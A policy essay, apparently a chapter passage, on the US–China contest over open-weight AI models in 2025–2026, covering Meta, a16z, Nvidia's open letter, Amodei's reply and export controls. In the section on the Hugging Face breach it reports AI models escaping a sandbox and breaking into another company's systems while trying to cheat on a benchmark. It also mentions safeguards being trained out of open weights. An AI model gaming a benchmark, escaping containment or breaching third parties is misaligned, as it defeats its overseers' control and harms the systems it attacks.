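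Meta replied that one outdated American model was irrelevant when Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American companies. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called ChatBIT's 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison is misleading because fine-tuning needs little data. Meta had already trained the original model on about a trillion tokens, which taught it the language and a great deal about the world, so the PLA's researchers could manage with 100,000 records. However, such a small collection does limit how much ChatBIT could learn about war.

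Meta's point about Chinese alternatives is stronger. Releasing Llama helped the PLA only to the extent that Llama was better than whatever else the researchers could have used. It may have been better in early 2023. By late 2026 the best open models were Chinese, so another American model that was equally good would give the PLA little.

But this defence works only for models that are no better than China's own. Clegg wants American open models to surpass Chinese ones, and if one did, the PLA would have a good reason to download it. Meta can't rely on Llama being outdated while promising that American open models will lead the world. Aschenbrenner worries about models far more capable than Llama, and the ChatBIT episode is little evidence of what would happen if a company released one.

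### What open weights offer a defence ministry

Kaplan (2025) gives Meta's view of Llama's military advantages in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*. A ministry with Llama's weights can run the model on its own computers, including classified networks with no outside connection, so its secrets never pass through an AI company's servers. It can also fine-tune the model on secret data and put a small version on a device in the field.

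Having its own copy of the model also makes a ministry less dependent on its supplier. The copy keeps working if the developer raises prices or loses interest, and the ministry can hire any of several firms to host and adapt it. The hardware can be ordinary machines that a foreign army could also buy. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), that model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Apple desktop computers.

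With an open model, the ministry has to provide the computers, engineers and security that a closed developer would normally supply. It usually has to accept a model some months behind the best closed ones. Its adversaries can download the same weights and take their time searching for inputs that make the model fail. Many of those weaknesses may remain after fine-tuning.

The military advantages come from the Pentagon having the weights, and almost none of them depends on the public having them too. A closed lab could give the Pentagon a copy under contract, which it could run and fine-tune on a classified network. Public release adds more competition among hosting firms and more scrutiny by outsiders. These are useful, but they are modest benefits when release also gives the PLA the same file. The benefits to the armed forces therefore do not justify publication on their own, and Clegg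 also needs his argument about a world standard.

Little is publicly known about how armed forces have used Llama since. In September 2025 Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, extended access to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and EU institutions. The US government had approved Llama for federal agencies a day earlier, according to The Sun (Malaysia). Kaplan wrote that Llama had helped develop tools for the US military, but the only project he described was a pilot with an Army support command, which tested whether AI and augmented reality could speed up routine repairs. This is Meta's own account, and armed forces would keep more sensitive uses secret. On the public evidence, neither the American nor the Chinese military has gained much from Llama.

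### Meta's turn towards closed models

Meta became more cautious about openness while widening military access. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. That November, LeCun announced that he was leaving to start his own company.

In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break with Llama, which had a middling reception. Zuckerberg said at the time that the Muse family would also include open models.

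The first of these, Muse Glimmer, came out in August. Nolan's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026) describes it as a group of models small enough for a laptop and distilled from Muse Spark. Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that this would happen within weeks, but Meta did not release them until 15 October. By then Muse Spark was no longer Meta's best model. The company had just launched two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) noted.

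| Model | Release in 2026 | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | No |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Yes, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October | No |
| Muse Spark Open | October | Yes, under Meta's own licence |

Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology. This policy is in tension with Zuckerberg's public position. He argued in an August essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and Kitson notes that he later suggested it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret, as Meta now does with Muse Wonder.

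Commercial motives probably explain some of these changes. NDTV reported in 2024 that Zuckerberg had opened Llama to gain more control over the next wave of technology, a strategy that works only if Meta's models are widely used. Nolan suggests that Meta may have returned to openness in August to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Giving a model away loses a company little income while it trails the leaders, but more once it has a model good enough to sell against theirs.

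Clegg's argument can still hold after this change, in a narrower form. To set a world standard for open models, America needs the best open model, which can be weaker than its best closed one. Zuckerberg takes this position in his essay, where he opposes restrictions on foreign open models and wants American ones to be the best in the world. Wang told reporters that he expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open, and he welcomes it. By that reasoning, even ChatBIT was a small success for the American standard, whereas Aschenbrenner treated Chinese models built on Llama as copies of American work.

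With its frontier models, though, Meta has moved towards Aschenbrenner's position. It does not explain whether "security" means theft by states or misuse by criminals, but it has decided that some weights are too valuable or too risky to publish. It also seems to have dropped the military ban for its smallest open models. Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, does not restrict military use, so the PLA would not breach it by building a weapon with Muse Glimmer. This probably does the United States little harm, because the old ban did not stop the PLA, and American contractors no longer have to ask Meta for an exception.

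The armed forces that adopted Llama can keep their copies, but Meta has moved its efforts to Muse, and those forces have no right to the weights of Muse Wonder. Open weights make a ministry independent of its supplier only for the model it already has. Clegg's American standard has the same weakness because it depends on a steady supply of strong new models, which Meta can stop releasing whenever its interests change.

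## Andreessen Horowitz's claim that open models are America's advantage

In its December 2025 submission on federal science policy, Andreessen Horowitz called open-source AI "a significant U.S. competitive advantage". The firm argued that startups and researchers can build on a shared model instead of repeating one another's work, whereas closed platforms protect established companies by making it costly for customers to leave. It asked the government to fund research on open models, require federally funded projects to release their non-sensitive data for AI training, and build a cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips for startups and academics.

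Horowitz also argues that people in other countries will adopt the models they can download, and that those models carry their makers' values. In its notes to his April 2026 interview, a16z described model weights as "encoded values" that will shape how billions of devices interpret free speech or Tiananmen Square, and complained that America had handed this influence to Beijing by favouring closed models. He returned to the subject in July, and a16z summarised his case as one for security, innovation and competition.

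A startup saves money with a free model whether it comes from California or Beijing, so it only needs access to one, but spreading American values requires the world to choose American models. Andreessen expressed both ideas in January 2025, when he called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" and also "a profound gift to the world". The first phrase compared R1 to a rival's triumph, though American startups could still use the model.

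Andreessen Horowitz profits from access to open models. It has invested in open-source developers and in Anysphere, whose Composer 2 model for the Cursor coding platform was built on Moonshot's Kimi, according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot. A ban on Chinese models would have hurt a company in the firm's portfolio. That interest helps explain why the firm opposes restrictions on open models while warning about Chinese values, though it doesn't refute the firm's argument.

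The evidence for the claim about values is mixed. Training determines which questions a model evades, and Chinese developers have to follow their government's censorship rules. But anyone who has the weights can retrain them. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects China censors. Most users won't retrain a model, but many use one for work such as coding, where politics rarely comes up and hidden security flaws would matter more. According to Semafor, Senator Tom Cotton warned the commerce secretary in July 2026 that Chinese open models may contain backdoors and that audits offer only limited assurance, but he did not claim that any backdoor had been found.

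### Who leads in adoption

Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, doubted that America had the advantage. *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’* (Nolan, 2025), which takes its title from him, reports that he told a conference in Riyadh in October 2025 that the most powerful open models were nearly all Chinese. The exceptions he gave were the French company Mistral and a few small, specialised American models.

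Download figures from the same period show a narrower Chinese lead. In November 2025, researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, estimated that Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads over the previous year and American developers 15.8 per cent. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while a test script may download the same one every night.

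Martin Casado, another a16z partner, gave a much larger figure. He told The Economist in August 2025 that there was about an 80 per cent chance that a startup pitching to the firm with a product built on open models was using a Chinese model. People have repeated this as a figure for all American startups, but if only a quarter of them built on open models, for example, his estimate would mean that a fifth of all startups used Chinese models. The estimate was also his impression of the companies that pitch to him, not a survey result.

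By late 2026 Congress was worried about the same trend. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models. They found that the models were widely used across the economy, although much of that use is hard to track. They concluded that America had no open alternative that could compete on price and performance. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and stocktaking among the uses at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere.

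Midha had expected a wave of American open models to begin within three to five months, by March 2026. The large releases came later. In October, Meta published Muse Spark Open and the startup Reflection AI released its first model, Beam. By Raschka's count, the leading American open model was still almost twice as far behind the closed frontier in December as the leading Chinese one. At least for the models themselves, the American advantage that a16z described in 2025 was therefore one it hoped to create.

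How much China gains from its lead depends on how hard its models are to replace. The committees compare them with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which rural American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The committees say replacing a model can take months. That is plausible for a company that has fine-tuned the model and built products around it, but a company that has done neither can switch much faster.

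The committees also note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, but a company can usually keep using a version it obtained under an earlier, permissive licence. Like a defence ministry using Llama, it depends on the developer only for newer versions. The leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support, so they have yet to show that giving models away is profitable.

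### The letter of July 2026

The release of Kimi K3 turned this contest into a dispute over a ban. Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering banning Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and preserve the American lead. On 24 July Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to promote an open letter against restrictions. He resigned on 12 November, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

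Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that America's leadership depends on spreading AI through every sector, not on having one frontier model. In its account, open weights let a hospital or a small business use a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay frontier prices only for hard problems. They also create competition among cloud companies and chip makers as well as model developers, and let customers keep control of their data. The signatories want the government to give startups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions". They defend distillation as a common technique and would deal with unlawful extraction through targeted legal measures.

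The signatories define leadership in terms of diffusion, which avoids Aschenbrenner's question of relative lead. If diffusion is the goal, an American factory using a Chinese model counts as a success. The signatories never mention China, although Chinese models had started the dispute.

The first version had 25 signatories, including a16z, Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and Mistral. PPC Land counted 77 by 27 July. A later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 200, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. Interconnects, which Lambert writes for, also signed it, as did DoorDash, whose use of Chinese models the House committees were investigating at the time.

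Many signatories had money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that every additional model creates demand for Nvidia's chips. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes the general strategy as commoditising a complement, or making something cheap so that people buy more of the product that goes with it. OpenAI's reasons are less obvious, since it mostly sells closed models. Forlini suggests it may fear the government deciding which models companies can offer.

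Truth on the Market also answers Dean Ball's objection that free models will deprive the frontier labs of investment. It argues that customers who need frontier abilities will keep paying for them, and that those who switch have decided the abilities aren't worth the extra price. This is a good answer for customers, but it doesn't settle the matter for a government that wants a frontier lead. Routine work may supply much of the income that pays for training the next model, and customers could sensibly move that work to free models, leaving the country with a smaller lead than its government wants.

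### Why nobody can take back a released model

The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) make the same point in *Beyond the Binary*. A developer can delete its own copy and close the download page, but it cannot disable the copies on other people's computers or force those people to install a correction. Users can also train the safeguards out of their copies. The House committees say that doing this to one recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

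A closed developer can withdraw a model almost at once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. According to Lawfare, officials were worried about a possible way around the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

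The power to withdraw a model is useful in an emergency, but it gives foreign customers a reason not to depend on American services. Lawfare notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the next day and promised access without borders. The episode is better evidence for a16z's adoption argument than anything in its own submission. A Brazilian firm that had built its business on Fable lost access to the model because of a decision in Washington, which could not have happened with a model running on the firm's own computers.

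Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter in a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and rejected a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America's, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security service. Which models American startups download does not affect that danger. Instead of a ban, Amodei would restrict China's access to advanced chips and crack down on large-scale distillation.

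Amodei does see a particular risk in open weights when a model is capable enough to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, because its developer can hardly monitor its use and can't withdraw it. He therefore wants mandatory safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Tests of an open model would have to account for what people could do after removing its safeguards. He concedes that such testing would work only if China took part. Anthropic, too, has a commercial interest, because it sells closed models and competes with the Chinese labs that his other measures would slow down.

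Amodei agrees with much of the letter but disputes its claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The signatories' examples come from cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often distribute a fix within days, so their argument may be right for software but wrong for viruses. Tech Policy Press takes a similar middle position, calling a ban a terrible idea but denying that open models should be exempt from rules on reducing risk.

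### The breach of Hugging Face

Both sides could point to an incident that July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios called it a live test of Amodei's argument about control. But the models were closed, so keeping their weights private had not prevented the break-in, and the signatories had warned that closed models can fail too. The incident also supports Amodei, though less directly, because OpenAI could shut down or retrain its models afterwards, and nobody could do that to an equally capable model on thousands of private computers.

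The investigation supports the signatories more clearly. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face first tried Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. Hugging Face then used Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2. An American company thus investigated an attack by American models using a model from Z.ai, also called Zhipu, which is on the Commerce Department's list of companies under export restrictions.

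Safeguards, rather than secret weights, stopped the closed models from helping. A closed lab could give vetted investigators a version with fewer restrictions, though a company under attack may not have time to apply for one. Open models also help attackers. The House committees cite public reports that attackers used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October. They also cite an American lab's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

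### What governments have done

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was close to a16z's position. It said open models had geostrategic value because they could become global standards, and it left developers free to decide whether to release their weights. A year later, officials disagreed over Chinese models. Axios reported that White House adviser David Sacks championed open weights while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying.

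No general ban followed. In November, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) described a milder plan to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. One such company is Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hoped to discourage the practice without angering industry or Beijing. Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance was still asking lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open models.

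Congress has focused on what the government itself uses. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* summarises a restriction that is already law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two broader proposals.

| Measure | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act | Use of AI from DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer, in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work on defence contracts | Law |
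| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill | Pentagon use of models from ten named Chinese developers, and of models derived from them | Not law by mid-October 2026 |
| H.R. 10670, the China FIREWALL Act | Federal use of models from "foreign entities of concern", and of software built on them | Introduced on 1 October 2026; not law by mid-October |

The proposals would reach well beyond Chinese companies. Section 1651 counts a model as derived if its makers substantially relied on fine-tuning or distilling a restricted one. Cursor's Composer 2 would probably qualify, and Thinking Machines' Inkling might, since its developers used text from Kimi K2.5. An American startup that used a Chinese model to save money would then be unable to sell to the Pentagon. By calling open models America's "advantage," a16z obscures this conflict between cheap access and American control.

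Lawmakers have also proposed a bill to encourage the adoption of American alternatives and publicise the risks of Chinese models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Promoting American models fits a16z's argument better than banning their release would. Just Security argues that shutting down American open models probably wouldn't slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones.

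Export controls are a poor tool for open models because they regulate transfers. A government can forbid a company to send a chip or a private file to a particular buyer, and punish it for disobeying. But once the company publishes the file, anyone can download it and pass on a perfect copy. A later order binds the developer but doesn't remove the file from computers abroad. Just Security therefore expects controls on open models to be porous and ineffective. Khawam thinks they can still work at the right chokepoints. A government could intervene before release or restrict the chips needed to run the largest models, but restricting chips would give little control over a model like Muse Spark Open, which runs on two desktop computers.

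China's own proposal reflects the same limit. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with public consultation until 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover models deployed abroad that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or other online services. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so American companies could keep the Chinese weights they have. New open releases could need a licence, and the ministry promises a simplified procedure for these.

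Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro during the consultation, so the draft rules had not stopped Chinese releases. But they would make it easier for a Chinese lab to sell access to its best model than to give it away. Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. If Beijing used its licences to hold those models back, American developers could more easily lead in open models, but American startups would lose their main source of good free ones.
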